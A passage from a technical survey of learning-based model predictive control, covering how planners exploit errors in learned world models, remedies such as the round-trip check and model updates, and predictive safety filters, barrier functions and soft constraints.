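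A longer horizon gives the controller more time to return to the safe set but also adds uncertainty. With a horizon of one step, the controller could go only one step outside the safe set and soon stopped learning much. A horizon of four steps gave the best results. With five, the last ellipsoid became so large that it often did not fit into the safe set, and exploration was slower at first.

For tasks with a goal, the controller plans a second path over a longer horizon to estimate the cost. Both paths must start with the same action, so the agent takes the best action it can find that still allows a safe return.

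### Feasibility proved and feasibility assumed

Even a valid error bound does not ensure that a plan will exist at the next step. The theorems differ in whether they guarantee this.

| Work | What the error bound covers | Existence of a plan at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | All steps, if the noise bound is correct | Proved |
| Dubied and colleagues | All steps and model updates, with probability 1 − p | Proved |
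| Prajapat and colleagues | All steps, with probability 1 − δ | Proved |
| Mazare and Ramezani | All steps, with high probability, for linear plants | Proved with high probability |
| Koller and colleagues | All steps, with probability 1 − δ | Not proved for the optimiser, but the old plan and the backup controller remain |
| Wang and colleagues | Each step separately | Not proved |
| Rahaman and colleagues | One whole run, with probability 1 − δ | Assumed |

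Each proof also assumes that a plan exists at the start, except the one by Koller and colleagues, whose method can begin with the backup controller in the safe set.

In their closed-loop theorem, Rahaman and colleagues prove that the vehicle avoids collisions throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ if the prediction regions are valid and the planning problem has a solution at every step. If the problem can lack a solution at some step, the guaranteed probability drops by the probability of that happening during the run. With δ = 0.1 and no solution at some step in 5 percent of runs, it drops from 90 to 85 percent. Large prediction regions are most likely to leave no free path in crowded situations, where safety matters most.

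The proof for updated Gaussian processes suggests a partial remedy. The coverage guarantee of Rahaman and colleagues applies to all forecasts in a run at once, so an agent's true position at a given time lies in every region the predictor has issued for that time. A controller could intersect these regions so that new forecasts don't invalidate the rest of an old plan. It would still need a safe way to extend the plan by one step, and even a stopped car may not be safe if another vehicle can drive into it.

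## How optimisation selects plans that the model gets wrong

A tube built from an error bound that holds at every state and action covers any plan, however the planner found it. Large neural networks rarely have such a bound. Their developers usually know only the average error on test data, and an optimised plan is not a random sample from those data. The planner compares hundreds or thousands of candidates and carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost, which is often a plan whose cost the model underestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation.

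### The selection effect

Suppose a planner must choose between one good plan, with a true cost of 5, and a number of bad plans, each with a true cost of 8. The model predicts the good plan's cost exactly, but its error on each bad plan is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A bad plan looks better than the good one only if the model underestimates its cost by more than 3, which happens for about one bad plan in 740. The model is equally accurate however many bad plans there are, but the planner picks a bad one 1.3 percent of the time when there are 10, 13 percent when there are 100, 74 percent when there are 1,000, and almost always when there are 10,000.

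Unlike model error, a random disturbance such as a gust of wind does not get worse when the planner compares more candidates, because it hits the plant after the planner has chosen.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, derive how the effect grows with the number of candidates. They assume that the errors are independent of the true costs, average zero, and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For N candidates fixed in advance,

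> average true cost of the chosen plan − lowest true cost among the candidates ≤ 2σ√(2 ln N).

If all candidates are about equally good in reality, the chosen one looks better than it is by roughly σ√(2 ln N), which is 3.7σ for 1,000 candidates and 5.3σ for a million. Only differences in error between candidates affect the ranking, so a model that underestimates every cost by 3 still ranks the plans correctly.

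The logarithm grows slowly, but most planners don't choose from a fixed list. The cross-entropy method (CEM), a common planner for neural network models, samples a few hundred action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost and samples the next batch around them. If their predicted cost is low because of model error, the next batch comes from the region where the model is wrong.

Other planners adjust a plan step by step along the gradient of its predicted cost. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write the predicted cost as the true cost minus an underestimate o(a), so the direction of each step is

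> −∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇o(a).

The first term lowers the true cost, and the second increases the model's underestimate of that cost. Even a small error can dominate the search if it changes steeply with the actions.

### When the model ranks two policies the wrong way round

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation a formal definition. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value J_T(π) is the expected sum of rewards if the system follows the transition model T, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its size for some discount factor γ below 1. Let T describe the plant and T′ the learned model. The pair is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ with

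> J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

Policy π is then better on the plant, but optimising in the model favours π′.

The paper proves that exploitability is almost unavoidable on any set that contains a policy and all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. Two models are exploitable on such a set unless they rank all its policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

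The proof compares the gradients of the two values. If they point in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy can raise one value and lower the other, and stepping forwards and backwards along that change gives the required pair. If they point in the same direction everywhere, the two orderings are identical. Restricting the search to good policies doesn't help, because the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best one is still large enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem doesn't always apply to a finite list of policies, but the paper found no simple condition that guarantees an exception.

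The definition counts even a tiny reversal. The paper therefore calls a pair ε-exploitable only if both differences exceed ε, and derives how far ahead a planner can look without this happening. Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-state distributions. The effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ) measures how far ahead rewards still count. By the simulation lemma, a standard result on planning with a wrong model, no policy's value differs between the models by more than

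> B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

If the models disagreed about π and π′ by more than ε in both directions, the two policies' value differences between the models would add up to more than 2ε. At least one would then exceed ε, which is impossible if B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon

> H(ε, δ) = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For example, let ε = 1, the highest reward obtainable in one step. With δ = 0.01 the safe horizon is 11 steps, and with δ = 0.0001 it is 101. A model must therefore be about a hundred times more accurate to allow a horizon ten times as long. The paper shows that the bound is tight by constructing a pair of models that reaches it.

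Replanning changes neither δ nor γ. A controller that replans at every step but counts rewards 100 steps ahead uses the same model over the same effective horizon each time. Shortening the horizon reduces the possible reversals, but the plan may then leave out later consequences or be too short to reach its terminal set.

The formula is little use for a deterministic plant with continuous states, because total variation ignores how close two states are. If the model predicts a tank level of 2 and the real level is 2.2, δ is 1, as if the prediction were completely wrong, and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. The theorems cover only finite sets of states and actions.

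### More search, worse plans

Recent experiments have measured exploitation in latent world models. These models convert a camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predict how actions change it. The planner minimises the distance between the predicted final latent state and the latent state of a goal image.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested whether a longer search gives better plans. They used 148 problems from Wall, a simulated task in which an agent has to go through a door into the next room. The world model was DINO-WM, and CEM sampled 300 action sequences in each of 30 iterations. After every iteration, the researchers executed the current plan from the original starting state.

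The success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. By the thirtieth iteration, the plan failed on 52 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. With another world model, LeWM, success fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

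Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts success but execution fails. They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that some earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8 percent. The worst case was DINO-WM on Wall with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a planner that averages its samples, giving more weight to those with lower predicted costs.

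They measured the selection effect directly by executing 50 candidates from the same iteration on Wall. At iteration 10, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44 percent did, so model error accounted for more than half of the predicted difference.

The error on Wall came from a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on validation data looked normal. The planner then found actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 0.39 to 0.82 and lowered the share of lost problems from 52 to 5 percent.

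No score that Tian and colleagues computed from the predictions reliably detected the failing plans. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan above a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better than guessing, because most failing plans had predicted final states as close to the training data as real images are. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. Scores based on the size of the actions reached 0.63 on Wall, where many failing plans used unusually large actions, but no more than 0.56 on Cube.

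Planners can also fail because they search too little. Jia and colleagues distinguished this from model error by computing the predicted cost of an action sequence known to solve the task. If that cost is lower than the cost of every candidate, the planner would have chosen the solution if its search had found it. This was the case in 17 of 20 failures on a set of PushT problems, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a goal position. On Metaworld, a set of robot arm tasks, the known solution never had the lowest predicted cost. The cost measure was sound there, since it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 on the images that the plans actually produced, compared with 0.54 on the predicted images.

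Quadrupling the search size lowered the true cost only where the failures came from too little search. Tian and colleagues' PushT results are consistent with this, as DINO-WM with CEM lost none of the problems it had solved. But the cause of the failures depends on more than the task. When Jia and colleagues stored the PushT models' weights at lower precision, most failures came from errors in the predicted cost.

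### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Tian and colleagues' remedy, which they call the round-trip check, compares a plan's actions with its predicted states. They train a small network to infer from two consecutive latent states which actions lead from one to the other. If the inferred actions differ from the planned ones, the predicted states are inconsistent with the plan's actions.

The world models predict one latent state for every five actions, and different sequences can lead to the same state. For example, moving right twice and then resting three times has the same result as resting first and then moving. The network therefore infers only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom it predicted this sum almost perfectly, but a network that predicted the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

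The planner then minimises ĉ(a) + λr(a), where ĉ is the predicted cost, r is the mean squared difference between the planned and inferred sums, and λ sets the weight of the check. It ranks a good plan above an adversarial one if

> λ[r(adversarial) − r(good)] > ĉ(good) − ĉ(adversarial).

The check therefore doesn't have to identify every bad plan. It only has to outweigh the false advantage in predicted cost.

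| Success rate with CEM | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| One plan with the check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Replanning | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Replanning with the check | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

On Cube, success was 6 percentage points higher with replanning than with one plan, and the check added another 11. On TwoRoom, the gains were 8 and 2 points. On Wall, the rise from 0.39 to 0.88 came partly from shorter searches, because the replanning protocol stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate. The first plan solved 0.54 of the problems, and a second raised this to 0.88. With the check, the first plan solved 0.66, but the final result was only one point higher.

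The check increased planning time by 0.2 to 3.1 percent and did not require retraining the world model. It raised success for all seven planners with high failure rates. The largest gain, from 0.56 to 0.94, was for MPPI on Wall with JEPA-WM, a third world model. On Reacher, where the actions are joint torques whose effects do not simply add up, success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. The planners that rarely lost problems they had solved did not benefit significantly, and on PushT with JEPA-WM, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52.

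### When replanning corrects the mistake and when it repeats it

A new measurement corrects the controller's information about the state but does not change the model or the cost function. Replanning therefore helps if the plant can still recover when the error is detected and the model ranks the plans correctly from the new state.

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal behind a wall. If its model overestimates how far each move carries it, the robot falls short, and each new plan covers part of the remaining distance. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can pass through the wall, the robot drives up to it and stops. From there the model again predicts that the straight path leads to the goal, so the controller repeats the same move.

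Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, compared planning once with replanning on 144 episodes per task. With JEPA-WM and a large search, replanning raised success from 77.1 to 91.0 percent on PointMaze, where the agent steers a ball through a maze, and from 73.6 to 87.5 percent on Wall. On PushT, success rose only from 67.4 to 68.1 percent.

A second experiment suggests a reason. Zhang and Li executed the final candidates from a small search and ranked them again using the resulting images instead of the predicted ones. They measured the gap between the top-ranked candidate and the best one, on a scale where 0 means always picking the best and 1 means picking at random. On PointMaze, the gap fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of the bad choices came from prediction errors, which a new measurement can correct. On PushT, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53.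 Distance to the goal image would be a poor way to rank candidates there even with perfect predictions, and the planner uses the same distance every time it replans.

Some of the benefit of replanning comes from extra search. With a small search, replanning raised success on PushT from 12.5 to 36.1 percent, but it also ran the search six times. When Zhang and Li planned only once but searched the same total number of candidates, they solved 48.6 percent of the 144 problems.

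A planner that replans can also succeed often despite choosing bad plans. On PointMaze, JEPA-WM succeeded in about 90 percent of episodes with either search size. But with the small search, the top-ranked candidate failed in more than a third of the episodes in which another candidate would have succeeded. With the large search, the top-ranked candidate succeeded no more often than a random one. Zhang and Li recommend also reporting how often a single plan succeeds and how well the model ranks candidates.

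More time does not help a planner that keeps making the same mistake. Liu and colleagues extended PushT episodes from 90 to 150 steps for H-JEPA, which plans by gradient steps on several time scales. Its success rate changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Replanning cannot undo an irreversible first mistake, even if the new plan is accurate. Suppose a short route takes 10 steps but has a 10 percent chance of a fall from which the robot cannot recover, while a detour always takes 14 steps. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome chooses the short route. If a fall counts as 100 steps, the short route averages 19 steps, so the detour is better. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) scores plans by their expected time to the goal over several sampled futures, and lets a plan branch on what the agent will observe. Its method achieved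 the highest average success rate on nine tasks with random, irreversible outcomes. However, a danger that the world model never predicts does not affect the scores, because it never appears in the sampled futures.

### Scoring one step and executing another

Replanning can fail even with a perfect model if the planner scores only the end of the plan and executes only the beginning. Suppose a robot is 5 steps from its goal, plans 10 steps ahead and scores each plan by its distance from the goal at step 10. Resting for 5 steps and then moving scores the same as moving at once. If the robot chooses to rest first and executes only the first 5 steps, it is still 5 steps from the goal, and the next search may return the same plan.

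*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang) studies this mismatch in planners that optimise H steps but execute only the first K before replanning. Scoring the predicted state at step K repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom. Summing costs along the whole plan, as standard MPC does with stage costs, substantially repaired planning on a wider set of tasks. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) also includes intermediate states in the cost.

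Neither repair is enough if the agent must first move away from the goal, for example to reach a distant door. On unseen problems of this kind in TwoRoom, Vesessook and Yang reached at most 26.5 percent success with a single latent cost. Success was 78.8 to 92.7 percent when they planned through intermediate waypoints and used a separate local controller to reach them.

### Remedies for model exploitation

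Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the same 148 Wall problems, always executing a single plan.

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.39 |
| Three times as many candidates | 0.45 |
| Keeping each action within the range of the training data | 0.52 |
| Stopping the search early | 0.56 |
| Penalising disagreement among five models | 0.61 |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 |
| Correcting the training data with the simulator | 0.82 |

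Correcting the data worked best, but this requires knowing what is wrong with the data. On Cube and TwoRoom, keeping each action within its usual range lowered success slightly. The adversarial plans on Cube mostly consisted of ordinary actions in combinations that the model predicted badly.

**Penalties for uncertainty** lower a plan's score wherever the model is likely to be wrong. With a neural network, a common measure of uncertainty is the disagreement among several separately trained models. This measure misses errors that all the models share, and they are likely to share errors if they learned from the same faulty data. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes such a case in a driving task. The further ahead the world model predicted, the less information its states contained about obstacles. Disagreement among the models distinguished obstacles barely better than chance (AUROC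 0.52), and the vehicle avoided none of them unless it received their coordinates from outside the model.

**Staying near the training data** keeps the search where predictions are more accurate. Pham and Bera (2026) point out in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* that minimising the latent cost alone doesn't require the actions or the predicted states to resemble the data. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. They executed eight plans from each of three sources at 300 states and compared the outcomes with the same world model's predictions.

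| Source of the plans | Correlation of predicted and true ranking | Average underestimate of the error | True error of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Generator trained on recorded actions | 0.28 | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The model's ranking was informative for plans close to the data but useless for plans from a long search. Recorded actions gave the worst result, even though the model's ranking was best for them, because the researchers selected them by starting state and not by goal. Liu and colleagues train the generator, which takes both into account, on recorded action sequences labelled with the states they reached. The planner samples many proposals from the generator, improves each with a few gradient steps that penalise moving away from the original proposal, and executes the one with the lowest predicted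 cost.

Planning with five gradient steps achieved 89.1 percent success on AntMaze, compared with 67.6 percent for H-JEPA, and used 26 times less compute. Success was 78.7 percent without gradient steps and 44.7 percent with a single proposal and no ranking. In a test with one of the world models, success fell from 94.7 percent with two gradient steps to 90.7 percent with twenty.

If the model ranks plans poorly even near the data, ignoring its ranking can work better. Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 recorded action sequences that best matched the agent's start and goal positions and executed their average. This solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, while letting the model choose among recorded sequences solved at most 87. On PushT and Wall, where their planners failed mainly because they searched too little, starting CEM from recorded sequences worked better than averaging them. All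 these methods need recordings that contain something close to a solution.

**Retraining on the planner's own trajectories** should in principle correct the errors that planning exposes. Agrawal and colleagues planned with gradient steps, executed the plans in a simulator and added the outcomes to the training data. With replanning, success stayed at 76 percent on PushT and 80 percent on Wall, and rose from 68 to 88 percent on PointMaze. Even on PointMaze, retraining did not narrow the gap between the predicted and the true distance to the goal. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not solve the problem, because the predicted cost still has many poor local minima.

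They had more success with adversarial training, which needs no simulator. For each recorded transition, they change the latent state and the action slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and train the model to still predict the recorded outcome. This makes the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions. Success rose to 92 percent on PushT, 96 percent on Wall and 98 percent on PointMaze. With CEM, which doesn't follow gradients, predicted distance nearly matched true distance on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues also found no lost problems for CEM with DINO-WM on that task, but their results on Wall show that sampling doesn't always protect a planner from choosing plans the model gets wrong.

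**Updating the model inside the loop** addresses the repeated mistake directly. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) compares each new observation with the model's prediction and adjusts the model before the next plan. Each update is a single gradient step on the five most recent transitions and changes only a few layers of the network. In the example of the robot at the wall, the failed move becomes training data, so the model can learn that the straight path is blocked.

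On mazes with unfamiliar layouts, updating the last layer of the predictor raised a gradient planner's success rate from 53.3 to 66.0 percent, and updating the first layer instead raised it to 78.7 percent. On a version of PushT with unfamiliar block shapes, updating the model nearly doubled the success rate. The success rate with the fixed model often stopped rising after a few rounds of replanning, but it kept rising with the updated model. In a familiar maze, where the fixed model already succeeded in more than 80 percent of episodes, updating made almost no difference. In separate timing tests on PushT, an update added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each replanning step.

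Updating helped less when the researchers changed the colour of the block or its target marker to red, probably because the model uses colour to tell the two apart. A few gradient steps cannot supply features that the network never learned. The first update also comes after the first action, so it cannot prevent a collision caused by that action.

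## Safety filters, backup plans and the case of no feasible plan

None of these remedies ensures that the planner avoids plans the learned model gets wrong. Engineers can limit the damage by using a simple model with a proven error bound to determine which actions are allowed, and using the learned model only to rank those actions.

### Two models in one optimisation

Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, introduced the controller with two predictions per plan that Richards describes. Their plant follows x⁺ = Ax + Bu + g(x, u), where g is unknown but lies in a known set W at every permitted state and action. From the measured state, the controller predicts two paths with the same actions:

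> x̄⁺ = Ax̄ + Bu (the cautious model)
>
> x̃⁺ = Ax̃ + Bu + O(x̃, u) (the learned model)

The learned correction O can be a neural network or any other fitted function. The objective depends on the learned path x̃, but the constraints apply only to the cautious path x̄, which must stay within limits tightened to allow for every error in W and end in a robustly invariant terminal set. The proof of recursive feasibility uses only the constraints, so it holds for any objective and any correction O, even one that changes at every step.

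Suppose the controller is meant to hold the tank's level at 1, and the level must stay at or above 0, with an error of at most 0.2 per step. If the learned model wrongly predicts an inflow of 2 per step, the controller lowers the level as fast as it is allowed to. From a level of 1, the cautious model lets it order a drop of at most 0.8, because the planned next level must be at least 0.2. The level ends up close to 0, which is poor control, but it never falls below 0.

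Aswani and colleagues decided against using the learned model in the constraints as well, because it can be wrong and would widen the worst-case tube. If the tank's correction can take any value between −0.2 and 0.2, the learned model may differ from the plant by up to 0.4, twice as much as the cautious model can.

The paper's other guarantees do depend on the learned model. The guarantee that the state stays close to its target requires the correction to be continuous and smaller than some threshold, whose value the theorem doesn't give. If the correction converges to g in a suitable sense, which requires sufficiently varied data, the controller's actions converge to those of an MPC that uses g itself.

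### The predictive safety filter

The same separation works when the proposed action comes from a reinforcement learning policy or a human driver instead of a model. Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic", so any guarantees have to come from an added component. One such component is the predictive safety filter. Wabersich and Zeilinger developed it for linear models with a tube in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) and extended it to nonlinear models fitted to data in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018).

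Let u_L be the proposed action. In the nonlinear version, the filter solves

> minimise |u_L − u(0)| over u(0), …, u(N−1), subject to
>
> x(0) = x, the state just measured,
>
> x(i+1) = f̂(x(i), u(i)), x(i) ∈ X_i and u(i) ∈ U_i for i = 0, …, N−1,
>
> x(N) ∈ S_N,

where X_i and U_i are the tightened limits and S_N is the tightened terminal set. An additional constraint keeps the plan where the model's error bound is small enough. One step of the filter works as follows.

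1. The agent proposes u_L.
2. The filter searches for a backup path that starts at the measured state, stays within the tightened limits and ends in the terminal set.
3. If such a path can begin with u_L, the minimum is zero and the filter passes the action unchanged. Otherwise it applies u(0), the closest action that has a safe continuation.
4. If the search finds no path, the filter falls back on the last valid one. The linear version carries out its stored actions together with the tube's correction. The nonlinear version solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter for each step since the last success.
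5. When the backup path is used up, the state is in the terminal set, and a terminal controller takes over until the search succeeds again.

Suppose the tank's level is 0.5 and the agent proposes an order of −0.6. In the worst case, the level would fall to −0.3. The filter raises the order from −0.6 to −0.3, which leaves the level between 0 and 0.4. The backup path then holds the planned level at 0.4.

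The objective doesn't include the agent's task, so the horizon only has to be long enough to reach safety. In *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019) give the example of a car, where a short plan is enough to check that it can still brake to a low speed, but driving comfortably requires looking much further ahead.

Step 4 is necessary because the terminal set has to be safe but not necessarily invariant. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the nonlinear filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing up from hanging to upright (180 degrees) without going beyond 185 degrees on one side or 60 on the other. The terminal set contained all angles within 30 degrees of hanging and speeds up to 30 degrees per second, and the terminal controller switched the motor off. A pendulum that reaches 30 degrees at the full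 permitted speed leaves this set before it swings back, so a new plan may not exist at every step. If the terminal set is invariant for the planned system, as in standard tube MPC, the linear filter always finds a plan and step 4 is never needed.

With the filter, the learning method learned to swing the pendulum up in eight attempts, or 30 seconds, without violating any limits. The same method violated the limits when it ran without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. It kept a considerable safety margin, tightening the limits by 2 percent after one step and by 38 percent after twenty.

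The theorem guarantees safety for every such tightening if the model error is small enough, but it doesn't specify how small. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the tightening values by simulation. They used one standard deviation of the prediction as the error bound, which a normally distributed error exceeds about a third of the time. The experiment shows that the filter can work with a rough bound, but it doesn't establish a particular probability of safety.

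When the noise is unbounded, Wabersich and colleagues require only that the state meet its limits with a given probability at each step. This requirement is weaker than the nonlinear filter's goal of keeping a whole run safe with a given probability. They prove that their filter still finds a plan at every step.

A filter that intervenes too often prevents the agent from completing its task. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) attributes unnecessary interventions mainly to model uncertainty and short horizons. Its filter reduces the uncertainty during operation with set-membership estimation, and uses earlier backup plans to enlarge the terminal set. The paper tests the filter on simulated systems with up to 16 state variables.

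### Barrier functions and fixed backup policies

An older design uses a fixed backup policy. Engineers compute in advance a safe set and a policy that keeps the plant within its limits from any state in that set. The agent may take any action that is guaranteed to keep the plant in the set, and otherwise the backup policy takes over. Reinforcement learning researchers often call this kind of override "shielding". In the tank, a backup policy that always raises the level by 0.5 would replace the proposed −0.6 with +0.5, whereas the predictive filter changes it to −0.3.

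The safe set also depends on the backup policy. The car that needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second must start braking 25 metres from an obstacle if its only backup is to brake in its lane. A predictive filter could let the car drive closer if the next lane is free, because the filter searches for a new escape at every step.

A control barrier function replaces the search with a condition on the present action. Olucak and Cunis (2026), in *Input-to-state Stable Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Realtime Feasibility*, use a function h that is zero or negative exactly at the safe states. At each of these states, some permitted action must satisfy

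> rate of change of h ≤ γ(−h(x))

for every disturbance within the bound, where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The state may move towards the edge of the safe set, but ever more slowly, and it can't cross it.

For the car, let h be the stopping distance minus the distance d to the obstacle, so h = v²/(2a) − d, where a = 8 m/s² is the car's maximum deceleration. If the car brakes with deceleration b, then h changes at the rate v(1 − b/a). Let γ(s) equal s per second. At 20 metres per second and 45 metres from the obstacle, the condition allows the car to continue without braking. At 35 metres it requires b ≥ 4 m/s², and at 25 metres it requires full braking.

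| | Computed in advance | Computed at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed backup policy | A safe set and a policy that works throughout it | Whether the next state is certain to be in the set |
| Barrier function | A function h for the whole safe set | The closest action that meets one inequality |
| Predictive filter | A small terminal set, its controller and the tightening | A complete backup path |

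Finding h or a large safe set becomes very hard with many state variables. The predictive filter avoids this work but must solve a larger problem at every step. Olucak and Cunis use the barrier function to replace the horizon. They compute h and an approximation of the future cost in advance, then solve one small quadratic programme per step. The two functions must be compatible, so that some action always meets the safety condition and moves the state towards its target. Many controllers of this type add a slack variable so that they can give up progress towards the target when it conflicts with safety.

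### What the filter's guarantee depends on

All these methods need a correct error bound. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make the filter fail. Suppose the tank leaks 0.5, but the filter assumes at most 0.2. The order of −0.3 then takes the level from 0.5 to −0.3. The search for a new plan fails because no planned level is both at least 0.4 and within 0.4 of the measured one. The stored plan orders +0.35, which is less than the leak. If the leak stays at 0.5 and the filter keeps following this plan, the level sinks towards −0.6, even though the pump can add twice as much as the leak removes.

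The terminal set must also be safe in reality. A stopped car is a valid terminal state in front of a wall but not on a railway crossing. Some plants have no suitable set. Aswani and colleagues note that their invariant set can be empty, for example because the errors are too large for the available actions to correct.

The proofs also assume that the controller knows the state. If the tank's sensor reads 0.6 when the level is 0.5, the filter allows −0.4, and the level can fall to −0.1. Aswani and colleagues allow for bounded measurement noise by enlarging W. An agent that infers the state from camera images would also need a bound on its error.

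Finally, the filter enforces only the constraints someone has written down. If a reactor's constraint limits only the temperature at one sensor, the filter will permit actions that overheat another part of the vessel. And if the constraints apply only at measurement times, the plant may exceed its limits between measurements.

### Soft constraints

If a disturbance exceeds its bound, the optimization problem may have no solution, but the controller must still send an action. According to *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022), most MPC implementations therefore soften the state constraints. They replace a limit such as x ≥ 0 with x ≥ −s, where the slack s ≥ 0 is the size of the violation, and add a penalty on s to the objective.

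A penalty is called exact if it gives the same solution as the hard limit whenever the problem with the hard limit has one. Suppose the objective is ½(x + 1)², which is lowest at a level one decimetre below the limit. With the hard limit, the best level is 0. A linear penalty ρs on the violation s gives the same level if ρ is at least 1. This threshold is the rate at which the objective would improve if the limit were relaxed. With ρ = 0.5, the optimiser accepts a violation of 0.5 decimetres. A quadratic penalty ½ρs² is not exact, because it leads to a violation of 1/(1 + ρ), which is small for a large ρ but never zero.

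With an exact penalty, the controller plans a violation only when no plan can avoid one. The action limits remain hard. Softening the state limits doesn't guarantee that a plan exists, because the terminal set may still be out of reach. Köhler and Zeilinger point out that simply softening the terminal constraint too can make the loop unstable.

Köhler and Zeilinger keep the constraints on the planned path but soften the requirement that it start at the measured state x. The controller may plan from a nearby state x̄ for which a valid plan exists, with a penalty λV(x, x̄) on the distance between the two states. This works for plants that are stable without control. If such a plant starts from two different states and receives the same actions, the two paths converge, so the real path approaches the planned one. Köhler and Zeilinger prove input-to-state stability for disturbances of any size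 and a bound on the total constraint violation. When λ is large and nothing unexpected happens, the controller behaves almost exactly like ordinary MPC. The method doesn't guarantee that the plant never breaks a limit, and they recommend robust MPC where violations are unacceptable.

No design can provide this for an unstable plant with limited actions. If x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and a disturbance pushes the state to 1.5, the next state will be at least 2 whatever the controller does.

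*Predictive control barrier functions* adds a recovery problem with soft constraints to the safety filter. This problem always has a solution, whose actions steer the state back to the set where the filter works. In the leaking tank, a recovery controller that aims for a planned level of 0.4 would bring the level to −0.1 and hold it there. That is better than −0.6 but still below the limit, because the controller's model doesn't include the larger leak.

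A solver that always returns an answer is therefore not evidence of safety. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (Li, 2025) adds a heavily penalised slack variable "to ensure recursive feasibility". If the slack relaxes the limits, the solver can report success even when its plan breaks them. As printed, however, Li's formula subtracts the slack from the permitted range, which makes the limit stricter and so cannot restore feasibility. Anyone who relies on soft constraints should record the slack at every step, since a positive value means the planned path breaks a limit, while zero shows only that the planned path meets the limits.

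### When stopping is unsafe

Many systems stop when the search for a plan fails. Stopping is a terminal controller like any other, and it is safe only if the stopped plant stays within its limits for every error that can occur. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a reactor that produces its own heat can overheat if the controller switches off the cooling.

In an unstable plant, even a short interruption in control can make recovery impossible. If x⁺ = 2x + u starts at 0.4 and the controller sends zero for two steps, the state reaches 1.6, and the available actions can't bring it back. Holding the last action is no safer in general. The stored backup path is a better default because the controller has already checked that it leads to a safe state. It is useful only if a separate process can carry it out when the main computer fails. Process plants have independent shutdown systems (interlocks)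 for this purpose.

### Answers that arrive late

An optimiser may also take too long. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) simulated a drone with a control interval of 50 milliseconds. Their robust MPC needed 42 milliseconds on average but 214 in the worst case.

As with the warm start, a controller that runs out of time can safely use any plan that meets the tightened constraints. Aswani and colleagues point out that in the design with two models, these constraints remain linear even if the learned model is nonlinear, so a linear solver can quickly find a safe plan. The controller can use the remaining time to improve it. If the constraints are nonlinear, a solver's intermediate results may violate them, in which case the controller should use the stored plan.

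A late answer is also based on an old measurement. In the tank without disturbances, the controller orders −0.6x, and the loop converges for any pump up to 10/3 times as strong as modelled. If each order takes effect one step late, the level near the target follows

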